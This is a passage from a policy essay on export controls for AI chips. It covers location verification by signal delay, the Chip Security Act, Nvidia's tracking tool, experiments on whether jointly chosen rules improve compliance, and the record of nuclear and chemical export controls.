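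The letters didn't, however, give the United States an effective remedy if the ministry kept delaying a visit. For 18 years BIS could complain, refuse later licences, or list companies case by case. The 2022 policy added a deadline and a penalty to a procedure both sides already knew how to follow. Without the 2004 understanding, the ministry might have found it much harder to agree within 60 days, because it would have had to accept foreign inspections in principle as well as the dates.

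### Consent at the time of purchase

Germany and Switzerland ask for permission earlier. Both inspect some of the weapons they export, and for those exports they require the buying government to agree in its end-use declaration that officials may inspect the goods later.

Switzerland strengthened its rules in 2012, after Swiss hand grenades sold to the United Arab Emirates turned up in Syria. In 2015, Germany decided to try inspections after delivery for small arms and some other weapons going to countries other than EU and NATO members and their close partners. It made its first visit, to India, in 2017. The buyer agrees to inspections while it still wants something from the seller, and refusing one years later would break a specific written promise and put the next order at risk.

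Consent to a visit doesn't guarantee that the goods will be there. When Swiss officials went to Lebanon in 2018 to inspect 40 rifles and submachine guns, they could find only nine. The inspection exposed the loss, but Switzerland's only remedy was to stop arms exports to Lebanon, which it did.

In the European schemes, the buyer of the weapons is usually a government, so the party that signs the declaration also controls the country's borders and military bases. This advantage would be hard to copy for AI chips, because a private data centre can invite American inspectors but can't authorise them to act officially in its country. The VEU programme dealt with this by asking for the operator's agreement and the host government's assurances. The European checks are also few and cover a limited number of weapons with serial numbers, so they provide little evidence of how well consent would hold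 up across hundreds of data centres.

### Measuring distance with light

Location verification would let officials check many more chips without travelling. The favoured method is a "ping". As Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, a server at a known place (a "landmark") sends a signal to the chip, the chip returns a reply that proves its identity, and the server measures the delay. Satellite positioning works poorly because the signals don't get through data centre walls and are easy to fake.

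Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so:

maximum distance in kilometres = 150 × delay in milliseconds

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore. If a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. It can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because a signal would need at least 17 milliseconds for the round trip. A chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away, should easily reply in time. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so the round trip would take about 3 milliseconds, plus any delay from the network equipment.

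A smuggler can slow a reply down but can't speed it up, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply means little, because the network may be busy or the cable may take a long route. The test is less useful near a border. Chinese territory begins less than 150 kilometres from Hanoi, and light makes that round trip in about a millisecond. Few real networks are fast enough to rule out a location in China.

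Someone could cheat by extracting the secret key that proves a chip's identity and using another computer in Malaysia to reply in its place. Keeping the smuggled chip offline is simpler. The missing reply would be suspicious, but chips also break, sit in warehouses or run on closed networks for legitimate reasons. If 1% of a million chips failed to reply for such reasons, officials would have 10,000 to account for.

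CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by Feldgoise, Dohmen and others, is cautious because of these difficulties. It finds pings backed by physical inspections more robust than alternatives such as inventory software and inspections by video or post. It predicts that such a system would produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but argues that the system's shortcomings have received too little attention. In South-East Asia, one officer would at present have to follow up all the leads.

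CSET also recommends making one body responsible for tracking where each chip should be, even after several changes of owner, and having an independent, BIS-certified party run the servers. Otherwise a company could end up reporting on its own customers or on itself.

Even a perfect tracking system would show only where the chip is, so it couldn't detect the remote use that the November 2026 rule targets. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published in Tech Policy Press, makes a similar point. It also argues that tracking is not feasible at scale, which is harder to accept now that Nvidia has a tracking tool in use.

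### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would require advanced AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export and would require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act hoped to pass it as part of the annual defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the versions of that bill that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved by mid-October. In mid-November, Congress was still considering whether to include the Act and two other chip security bills in the final text, which was due in December.

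The Chip Security Act could be met with checks less strict than electronic tracking. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-lawyer, quotes the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism that can reliably verify whether someone has diverted a chip, "to the maximum extent practicable". The mechanism could be a ping, a periodic audit or an inventory at the approved site. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists company attestations as another option. If Commerce accepted attestations alone, the Act would only add another signed statement to the existing ones.

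Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, as inspections under nuclear safeguards can be, so a company could move incriminating items before the inspectors arrived. With smuggled chips, the operator would usually need to hide the fact that servers are missing, and advance notice would also give it time to borrow or fake some to fill the racks.

The text leaves room for operators and suppliers to influence the method. CSET likewise suggests an initial flexible period in which each responsible company uses the form of verification it prefers, after which BIS could make the best one compulsory. This would let the industry help shape the requirement, but reluctant companies could choose the weakest method until the period ended.

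### Backdoors, costs and Nvidia's own tool

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had never put anything in writing, but that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, so this account rests on Foster's word, but it fits the technical evidence better than the trade group's letter does.

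Cost is not a strong objection either. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by IAPS, a think tank that helped develop the ping proposal, estimates that a software version would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET, whose design needs inspectors as well as software, calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial".

Nvidia's public complaint was about security. It wanted chips with "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, says the Act forbids such features. The passage it quotes is a little narrower, stating that nobody may read the Act as requiring a mechanism that could impair a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This would stop Commerce from using the Act to demand a kill switch, but it is not a general ban on building one.

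Recipients have less reason than American lawmakers to find location tracking reassuring. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and cited American calls for chip tracking. Beijing also wanted customers to buy Chinese chips, so it had another reason to complain. Still, a foreign buyer can't easily verify that software that reports a chip's location to an American company or agency does nothing else. Buyers would have less to worry about if outsiders could inspect the code and an independent body ran the servers.

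Nvidia has meanwhile acted before the law required it to. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across sites. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the data could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not comment on whether this could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool, so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It also said it would continue its own post-shipment visits to customers' sites.

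So far, the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, many fewer than Epoch AI estimates smugglers have taken to China. Operators that follow the export rules will also be the most willing to use it. A front company that plans to resell its servers within a month will not keep the software running, though Nvidia could refuse to supply a customer whose earlier chips could no longer be tracked.

Nvidia requires operators in Malaysia to install its Fleet Intelligence tool and can enforce this by withholding chips, without a licence condition or an act of Congress. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, notes that the tool is free and that the change matters particularly to Nvidia's partners in Malaysia and Singapore. Operators can use the tool to monitor their own equipment and to provide evidence to inspectors. But the requirement applies only to companies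 from outside the United States, so an American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia does not have to install it.

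## Theory and experiments on whether shared rules are better obeyed

The operators that must now run Nvidia's tracking tool, or add up their Chinese tenants' computing power for BIS, had no part in drafting either duty. Whether they would comply better if they had helped draft them depends partly on why people obey rules, which scholars have debated for decades. Nobody seems to have run an experiment on data centre operators. The closest evidence comes from students playing games for small sums, from surveys of drivers, taxpayers and offenders, and from industries that helped to regulate themselves.

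### Legitimacy, capacity or fear

Tom Tyler, a psychologist, argued in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) that people obey largely because they consider an authority legitimate. They judge legitimacy by whether the authority listens to them, decides neutrally and treats them with respect. Legitimacy in his sense makes people feel obliged to obey, which the US Justice Department's COPS Office distinguishes from fear of punishment or hope of reward.

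Thomas Franck, a lawyer, applied a similar idea to states in *The Power of Legitimacy Among Nations* (1990). He thought a rule had more "compliance pull" if its text was clear, if it treated like cases alike, and if it came from a procedure that states accept. By that standard, exempting American companies from the five-country licence requirement weakens its pull on their Malaysian competitors. *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999), by the political scientist Ian Hurd, distinguishes three reasons for a state to obey a rule: somebody forces it to, it gains by obeying, or it believes that it ought to.

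If these writers are right, an operator that helped to draft a customer identification duty should check its customers more carefully than one that received the same text from BIS, even if the penalties are identical. The difference should be greatest where nobody monitors compliance.

*On Compliance* (1993), by Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, argues instead that states mostly mean to keep the treaties they sign, and fail because the wording is ambiguous, because they lack staff or money, or because change takes time. On this view, sharing the rule-making helps if it makes the duty clearer or brings practical assistance. Operators consulted on the November 2026 rule would surely have asked whether two Chinese tenants share one allowance of computing power or have one each, but an imposed rule that answered the question would work just as well.

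George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). They argued that states often comply because they sign agreements that require little more than they would have done anyway. An agreement that requires a real change of behaviour also makes cheating more profitable, and so needs stronger enforcement. If they are right, sharing a duty would make no difference unless it changed the gain from cheating or the chance of punishment. It could even do harm, because a recipient with a say in the rules may use it to weaken the duty. Compliance would then rise, but as many chips would be diverted as before.

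A simple inequality shows where the disagreement lies. An operator deliberately breaks a rule if

G > p × F + V

where G is what it gains from the breach, p is the chance that somebody catches it, F is what it then loses, and V is the value it places on obeying for its own sake. Tyler, Franck and Hurd give reasons to think that sharing raises V. Downs and his co-authors would expect V to be small beside G when the stakes are high. The breaches that interested Chayes and Chayes are mostly not deliberate, so they fall outside the inequality altogether.

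### The same game under two names

Calling a licence condition a partnership does not change the duty, but it might affect how recipients behave. Psychologists have tested the effect of names using the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, though both would earn more if both cooperated than if both defected.

In *The Name of the Game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had American students play several rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They told some students it was called the Community Game and others it was called the Wall Street Game, and changed nothing else. About two-thirds cooperated in the first round under the first name and about one-third under the second. The players' reputations did not predict who would cooperate. In a second experiment, with Israeli pilots, the name also mattered far more than people who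 knew the players had expected.

The name might have made players want to cooperate, or it might have made them expect their partners to cooperate. Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012), in *Social framing effects*, tried to find out which. They too got more cooperation in a Community Game than in a Stock Market Game, but the difference vanished when only one of the two players controlled her own action. If the name had created a desire to cooperate, it should still have affected that player. They also had pairs play in turn, so that the second player knew what the first had done. Bernold and colleagues (2023), in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects*, explain that a name can change beliefs only when the players choose simultaneously, whereas a change in preferences should affect cooperation either way.

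A game's name can also have the opposite effect. In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), players of a similar game with repeated rounds contributed more when it was called the Wall Street game. The difference again disappeared once the analysis accounted for players' expectations of each other. Bernold and colleagues got mixed results from framing in their experiments.

A friendlier name for a chip rule would therefore help mainly by persuading each operator that the others will comply. That effect may not last long in a market where operators can see rivals serving customers they should have refused. It is also hard to predict what a name will suggest. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* cites a 1974 experiment in which people cooperated more in "international negotiations" than in "economic bargaining", but a Malaysian data centre company could reasonably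 think it was doing both.

### The same fine, chosen or imposed

The effect of helping to choose a rule is harder to test than the effect of its wording, because people who choose a rule differ from people who don't. Farmers break irrigation rules less often when they wrote the rules themselves, and Swiss cantons with more direct democracy have less tax evasion, but these farmers and the residents of these cantons may have been more cooperative to begin with. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) found a way to avoid this problem in *Institutions and Behavior*.

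In one experiment, 276 students at Brown University were divided into groups of four. Each student played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a random partner from the group each time, and then voted on whether to fine anyone who defected against a cooperating partner. The instructions never mentioned a fine, so players saw only a change in the points. Fifty points were worth a dollar.

| Own choice | Partner's choice | Points without the fine | Points with the fine |
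|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 50 | 50 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 10 | 10 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 60 | 48 |
| Defect | Defect | 40 | 40 |

Without the fine, a player always scores higher by defecting. With it, cooperating earns 2 points more than defecting if the partner cooperates, but 30 points less if the partner defects. Cooperating therefore makes sense only if the player is at least 94% confident that the partner will too.

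After the vote, the computer randomly selected whether to count each group's votes. If it did not count them, it randomly selected whether to apply the fine. Players learned whether the fine applied and whether the vote or the computer had determined this. Dal Bó and colleagues could then compare players who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, but differed in whether the vote or the computer had imposed it.

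In the next round, 82% of those who had voted for the fine cooperated when the vote had introduced it, compared with 58% when the computer had. Among those who had voted against it, the figures were 41% and 42%. Some opponents cooperated more in later rounds, partly because they kept meeting supporters who cooperated.

A fine chosen by vote raised cooperation by about 55 percentage points. Selection accounted for 4 of these, the fine itself for 36, and the act of choosing for roughly the remaining 14. Players also learn something about their partners from a vote, so the experimenters ran further sessions in which the computer imposed the fine and players learned that at least two group members had voted for it. Cooperation among supporters reached only 62.5%. On these figures, the information explains about a fifth of the gap between 58% and 82%.

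This effect may not apply to companies. Nearly all of it came from supporters in the lower-scoring half on the maths part of the SAT, an American university entrance test. Their cooperation was 86% after a vote and 38% after the computer's decision, compared with 77% and 76% among supporters with above-median scores. The groups were small, and another measure of strategic skill showed no such split, so the difference may be due to chance, but an operator with a legal department probably has more in common with the high scorers.

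### Where the effect disappears

*The Democracy Effect* (Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei, 2019) reanalysed the data with a different statistical method and again found an effect. The researchers then tried a task in which nobody's pay depended on what anyone else did. Participants added up sets of two-digit numbers, first for a fixed payment and then, in some groups, for a payment per correct answer. Choosing the payment scheme by vote did not make people solve more sums than having the computer choose it. This suggests that voting helps when people need to rely on each other, which fits the finding that names affect behaviour through expectations.

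By 2023 there were enough experiments for a survey. Markussen and Tyran (2023), in *Is There a Dividend of Democracy?*, cite about two dozen studies in which people cooperated more under rules they had chosen, and 16 with mixed, absent or negative effects. They decline to call the benefit an established regularity. A count like this is a crude guide, because the experiments differ a good deal and positive results may be easier to publish. The conditions under which the benefit shrinks are more informative:

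- **Larger groups.** In one experiment the benefit of voting was much stronger in groups of two or four than in groups of ten.
- **No discussion.** In another, voting raised contributions to a common fund only when players could also talk and make promises, even though the promises were not binding.
- **Outvoted minorities.** A 2020 experiment by Gallier with mild penalties found that voting improved the behaviour of those who wanted the penalties and worsened that of the people they had outvoted, by about as much.

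Culture may matter as well. An early experiment in Switzerland found that a mild penalty worked much better when players voted for it. Vollan, Landmann and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperation and authoritarian values*, repeated the experiment with students and workers in China, who cooperated most when the rule was imposed. The paper links this to norms of deference to authority. The result does not show that Chinese companies will defer to BIS, because the authority in the experiment was not a rival government. Markussen and Tyran also cite positive results from Uganda and Indonesia, so the pattern is not simply a difference between Western and non-Western countries.

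A successful vote may have effects beyond the rule in question. In Kamei's *Democracy and resilient pro-social behavioral change* (2016), people who had chosen a rule went on cooperating more under a later arrangement they had not chosen. But a bad process can reduce compliance. Apffelstaedt and Freundt (2018), in *Corrupted Votes and Rule Compliance*, had online participants elect rules of conduct. In some elections they charged people to have their votes counted, offered them money to vote differently, or excluded those with low incomes. Compliance then fell across the population, but only when the rule was to act for the benefit of others. A government that consults operators but lets one favoured company decide the outcome might get less compliance than one that doesn't consult them.

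People also obey many rules they had no say in. In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) ran online experiments with 14,034 people. In the basic version, between 55% and 70% followed an arbitrary rule that cost them money, even though they were anonymous. In the University of Amsterdam's *Why we follow rules even when no one's watching* (2025), Molleman attributes this partly to a belief that rules are legitimate. If so, people can find a rule legitimate without having helped to write it. But in *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule‐Following*, Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues (2025) found that examples of people breaking a rule led others to break it too. Reports of large-scale chip smuggling could have the same effect on operators.

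### Fair treatment and obedience to the law

Tyler's theory holds that fair treatment leads people to believe in an authority's legitimacy, and that this belief leads them to comply. Researchers have tested it far more than most theories, usually with surveys about the police. Walters and Bolger (2018), in *Procedural justice perceptions, legitimacy beliefs, and compliance with the law*, pooled 64 studies covering 95 samples and found that the link between fair treatment and belief in legitimacy was much stronger than the link between that belief and compliance.

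| Relationship | Pooled correlation | Shared variation |
|---|---|---|
| Fair treatment and legitimacy | 0.47 | 22% |
| Legitimacy and compliance | 0.14 | 2% |
| Fair treatment and compliance | 0.10 | 1% |

The last column gives the squared correlation, which is the proportion of variation that the two measures share. People who feel fairly treated are considerably more likely to see an authority as legitimate, but only slightly more likely to obey it. Small correlations can still matter across millions of drivers, but they matter less for chips, where a few large breaches cause most of the harm.

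Even these modest figures may overstate the causal effect. Most of the studies questioned people only once, so they can't rule out that law-abiding people simply think better of the police. In the 12 samples that followed people over time, legitimacy still predicted compliance, but fair treatment had no reliable direct effect. Walters had earlier found the reverse of the expected order among young offenders. Their belief in legitimacy at 18 predicted how fairly they felt treated at 19, but fair treatment at 18 did not predict legitimacy a year later. A 2013 review of police programmes found that they improved compliance and cooperation without improving belief in the legitimacy of the police, so greater legitimacy apparently wasn't what made them work.

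A larger review, Chan, Bradford and Stott's *A systematic review and meta-analysis of procedural justice and legitimacy in policing*, covers 123 studies and about 200,000 people. It found that both social identity and fair treatment were related to legitimacy. An operator in Johor may identify with a Malaysian regulator in a way it would not with BIS, even if BIS consulted it. That would be an argument for letting the host state enact and enforce the duty, but surveys about local police are weak evidence for how a multinational data centre would respond to regulation.

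### When companies help to regulate themselves

Firms have more lawyers than the average driver and more to gain from a loophole. The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which began in the late 1980s after the Bhopal disaster, is a well-known test. The industry association wrote the environmental and safety codes, and members promised to follow them. For years the association had no outside inspectors and did not expel members for poor performance. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical companies and found that members were improving their environmental performance more slowly. Companies that polluted more were also more likely to join. Membership may have protected their reputations while requiring little of them, roughly as Downs and his co-authors would have predicted.

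Bank regulation offers a closer parallel to self-reporting by operators. Under international rules introduced in the 2000s, large banks could use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied loans by German banks and found that the banks systematically underreported risk, and that those with more to gain did so more. The banks had a real part in applying the rule, and a regulator could not easily tell whether a bank's model understated its risk. BIS faces much the same difficulty when an operator states that a Chinese tenant is training a recommender system.

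The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft, went further and let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. After two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people, a House committee investigated and criticised the conflicts of interest in this arrangement. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the employees who replied said they had perceived undue pressure. These employees had professional standards of their own, and many presumably believed in the rules, but their managers had schedules to keep.

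Self-regulation has worked better where a government regulator stood behind it. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear utilities set up an institute to inspect each other's plants. Joseph Rees explains in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that they took it seriously because another accident anywhere could have closed the whole industry. Yet the institute criticised the management at the Peach Bottom plant for years with little result. Change came after the government regulator learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and shut the plant in 1987.

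Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, found something similar across American industrial sites that had promised to police their own environmental compliance. Sites were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to keep a promise made under an explicit threat of sanctions than one made voluntarily. The second finding gives some support to the legitimacy theorists, but it doesn't suggest that regulators can stop monitoring.

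### From 20 cents to a data centre

In the Brown University game, a player could gain 20 cents by cheating a cooperative partner, and the fine turned that gain into a loss of 4 cents. Tencent secured contracts worth $1.2 billion through Datasection, apparently lawfully at the time. In the inequality, V must therefore be weighed against a G that is billions of times larger. A respect for shared rules worth a few dollars to a student would make no difference to an operator unless it grew with the stakes.

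There is some evidence that larger sums do not necessarily drive out cooperation. In *Social Learning and Coordination in High-Stakes Games*, Oberholzer-Gee, Waldfogel and White (2003) studied a television show on which pairs of contestants played for their winnings in a game much like a prisoner's dilemma. Almost half cooperated, and the rate was the same for $200 as for more than $10,000. But the contestants were individuals on television, and $10,000 is less than the usual price of one H200. A company's directors also have to answer to shareholders for the business they turn away.

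The difference in incentives may matter more than the difference in scale. The students all gained if everyone cooperated. With chip controls, most of the benefit goes to the United States, and the operator mainly gets continued access to chips. A Chinese customer loses outright when the rule works, and the Chinese government believes that it loses too. None of the voting experiments described here asked people to approve a rule designed to keep something from them. Consultation is unlikely to make such a rule welcome, and the behavior of Gallier's outvoted players suggests that it could increase resentment.

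However, operators do have a problem trusting one another. An operator that refuses a doubtful customer may lose the contract to a competitor that checks less carefully, so it will refuse more readily if it expects its competitors to refuse too. If penalties and access to chips already make honest business about as profitable as breaking the rules, the operators are in something like the students' position after the fine. A customer-checking code that the main operators in one country negotiated face to face might then improve compliance. Separate talks between BIS and each operator would do less, because no operator would learn what its competitors had promised. For a duty such as filing a half-yearly list of chips, which costs an operator the same whatever its competitors do, the experiment with the sums suggests little benefit from either kind of negotiation.

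Participation should also help with honest mistakes, for the reasons that Chayes and Chayes gave, even among operators that resent BIS.

A front company that exists to resell servers will lie under either kind of rule. A shared rule can affect it only through other people. An operator or distributor that helped design a warning system, and receives warnings from it, may be more willing to report a suspicious buyer. That would raise p for the smuggler.

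## The record of nuclear, chemical and other dual-use controls

Governments have placed duties on buyers of nuclear and chemical goods for more than half a century. The evidence is less controlled than an experiment, but it comes from states and companies with a great deal at stake, some of which badly wanted to cheat. Recipients' influence over these arrangements also varied, so it is possible to ask whether the arrangements worked better when recipients had more say.

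The table compares four of these controls on the four questions, ordered from the most imposed to the most shared. In each case the recipient is a state, which passes much of the work on to its companies.

| Arrangement | Who wrote the duty | Whose law enforces it | What information comes back | What suppliers give or owe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier groups, for states outside them | The members | The exporter's | Published lists, some advice | Nothing binding |
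| Security Council Resolution 1540 | The Council's 15 members | Each state's own | Advice and training | The same duty for all |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | The negotiating states, led by the US and the Soviet Union | Each state's own, with international inspectors | Inspection findings, technical help | Peaceful cooperation and disarmament talks, but lighter duties for five states |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | The negotiating states | Each state's own, with international inspectors | Inspection findings, technical help | The same ban and inspections for all |

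### Clubs of suppliers

Supplier groups are informal associations of exporting states. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and the main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). The Australia Group followed in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran. It covers chemical and biological goods. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which keeps the list of end-use assurances mentioned earlier, dates from 1996. Members agree on control lists by consensus, and each applies them through its own licensing law.

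A country without nuclear weapons that wants a reactor from a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) must accept international inspection of all its nuclear activities. It also promises not to use what it buys for explosives and to ask the supplier before passing any of it on. Australia Group members consult each other before approving an export that one of them has already refused. This stops a refused buyer from simply turning to another member, but it also means a single unexplained refusal can cut a buyer off from most suppliers.

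Members share the obligation, since they write the control lists and exchange information about suspicious buyers. Non-members get the chance to buy, but have no assurance of supply.

Nobody can say how many weapons programmes the groups prevented. *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, concluded that controls could not completely block proliferation but made it harder. About three-quarters of countries and territories are outside the NSG, according to *The Peddling Peril Index (PPI) 2023/2024* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2024). The index describes how Iran and North Korea buy through countries with weak controls, often by declaring a false end user and then moving the goods on. Chip smugglers use much the same method.

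Consensus also makes the groups slow. Russia, a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, has reportedly vetoed recent additions to the Arrangement's list (SIPRI, 2024). The United States set its thresholds for AI chips on its own, so even other supplier states had no formal say in them.

### A law that every state had to pass

In early 2004 news broke that a factory near Kuala Lumpur had made centrifuge parts for Libya's nuclear programme. The customer was a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Malaysia, like most other countries, had no comprehensive export control law at the time.

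The Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 that April. It bars states from helping non-state actors, such as terrorists or smugglers, obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also outlaw such activities and "take and enforce effective measures" to control related materials, including at their borders, as the Nautilus Institute's *The UN Security Council Resolution 1540* explains. The resolution does not prescribe which export controls a state should use, according to a WTO guide, and it does not require controls on AI chips as such.

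In the Stimson Center's *A New Paradigm for Terrorism*, a former adviser to the committee that oversees the resolution argues that it made export controls more than a "Western" interest. Only a few years earlier, the adviser had not imagined that such controls could become mandatory for every UN member.

Many of the states that had to pass the laws disagreed. Fifteen governments had written a duty for all the others without the years of negotiation that a treaty needs. A policy brief from the Stimson Center calls this duty a "sweeping, unfunded nonproliferation mandate". The Stanley Center's *Southern Flows* describes a perceived lack of legitimacy and an "endemic absence of implementation capacity" in most countries.

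Resolution 1540 requires no sanctions against a state that neglects it, and the committee's experts have no agreed mandate to approach a government unless prompted, according to the Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*. Instead, states mostly get help with drafting laws and training officials. This help has sometimes been slow. The committee published its first voluntary guide to national export controls only in 2025 or 2026, and UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, reports that members of the Security Council were still asking for vacancies among the experts to be filled.

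By 2016, 90% of UN members, or about 174 states, had reported to the 1540 Committee on what they had done, according to United Nations records. But a state can report that it has no law, and the committee does not grade the answers. It compiles them into tables that, in its own words, "are not a tool for measuring compliance".

### Inspections in exchange for reactors

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 allows the five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 to keep them, though they promise to negotiate on disarmament. All other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology.

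The NPT and the chemical and biological weapons treaties promise the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information for peaceful purposes, but SIPRI points out that none of them obliges any state to hand over a particular technology. The IAEA runs a technical assistance programme, and developing countries have long complained that it gets less money than inspections do.

The inspections, known as safeguards, work like an audit. A state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check each plant's books against what they can measure:

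material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40, ships 30 and ends with 109, one kilogram is unaccounted for. It may be stuck in the pipes, or the scales may be slightly off. The IAEA's benchmark is 8 kilograms, roughly what a state would need for a first bomb, so this loss would not by itself suggest a weapons programme. Between inspections, cameras and seals show whether anyone has moved the material.

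Between 1991 and 2011, the IAEA's governing board found six states in breach of their safeguards obligations: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. That is only about 3% of the states with full safeguards, but the low figure overstates the system's success because most of the others did not want a bomb. Iraq had kept its declared material under inspection while running a secret programme elsewhere. The IAEA then drew up an additional protocol that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The protocol is voluntary, but most states have accepted it. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

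### Certificates for chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sets the same rules for all its parties, including the United States, Germany and India. Each must destroy any chemical weapons it has, declare certain factories and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

The trade rules reward membership. The convention sorts chemicals of concern into three schedules, according to their danger and how much industry uses them:

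- **Schedule 1** includes nerve agents. Parties may transfer them only to other parties, in small amounts and for purposes such as medical research.
- **Schedule 2** includes thiodiglycol, which goes into both inks and mustard gas. Since April 2000, parties have not been allowed to sell these chemicals to a state outside the convention, apart from some dilute mixtures.
- **Schedule 3** includes triethanolamine, a common ingredient of cosmetics. A party may sell it to a non-party, but only with an end-use certificate from that state's government.

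The certificate contains much the same details and promises as other end-use certificates and is just as easy to falsify. But exporters rarely need one, because only a few states, including Egypt, Israel and North Korea, remain outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. A state that finds the rule burdensome can avoid it by joining on the same terms as everyone else, whereas a Malaysian operator has no similar way to avoid the November 2026 chip rule.

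Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention has been good on its largest task, the destruction of declared stockpiles. Eight states declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and the last to finish destroying them was the United States, in July 2023. The convention failed in Syria, which joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes. Syria gave up its declared arsenal, but OPCW investigators later found that its air force had continued to use chemical weapons. Any party may demand a short-notice inspection of another, but none did in the convention's first 25 years.

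### Passing a law and enforcing it

Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, produce the broadest measure of national controls. Their index scores 200 countries and territories out of 1,300 points, using 104 indicators that mainly concern nuclear-related trade. Enforcement and the prevention of illicit finance each have twice the weight of legislation and four times the weight of international commitments.

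| Area | Maximum points | Average share achieved | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| International commitment | 100 | 58% | 58 |
| Legislation | 200 | 63% | 126 |
| Monitoring and detecting trade | 200 | 54% | 108 |
| Preventing illicit finance | 400 | 30% | 120 |
| Enforcement | 400 | 42% | 168 |

States have done much better at passing export control laws than at enforcing them, though even the legislation is patchy. Albright and colleagues judge the laws to be comprehensive in only 76 of the 200.

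The index's average score rose from 546 to 579 between the 2021 and 2023 editions. Some of the data sources changed in between, but scores also improved on the 99 indicators that stayed the same. The index relies heavily on governments' own reports, and its compilers checked the laws more thoroughly than they could check what customs officers do.

A high score doesn't mean a country is free of smuggling. Three of the five countries that BIS considers at higher risk of diverting AI chips (Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand) are among the index's 67 leading scorers. Singapore ranks fifth, ahead of Germany. Armenia ranks 49th, although American chipmakers' exports there multiplied as Russia looked for new suppliers. Smugglers go where the goods and shipping connections are, and good laws may not be enough to keep them away. The index was also designed with centrifuge parts in mind, and customs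 officers who can recognise those may know little about servers.

In *Complying by Denying* (2011), a statistical study of why some states have weak controls, Stinnett, Early and colleagues found that states with more capable governments had developed stronger ones, much as Chayes and Chayes would have expected. But richer states also tend to have more sensitive goods to protect and closer ties to the United States, so the effect of capacity is hard to isolate. In the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening UNSCR 1540*, Zahir Kazmi describes two decades of progress as "steady but uneven" and mentions politics as well as capacity.

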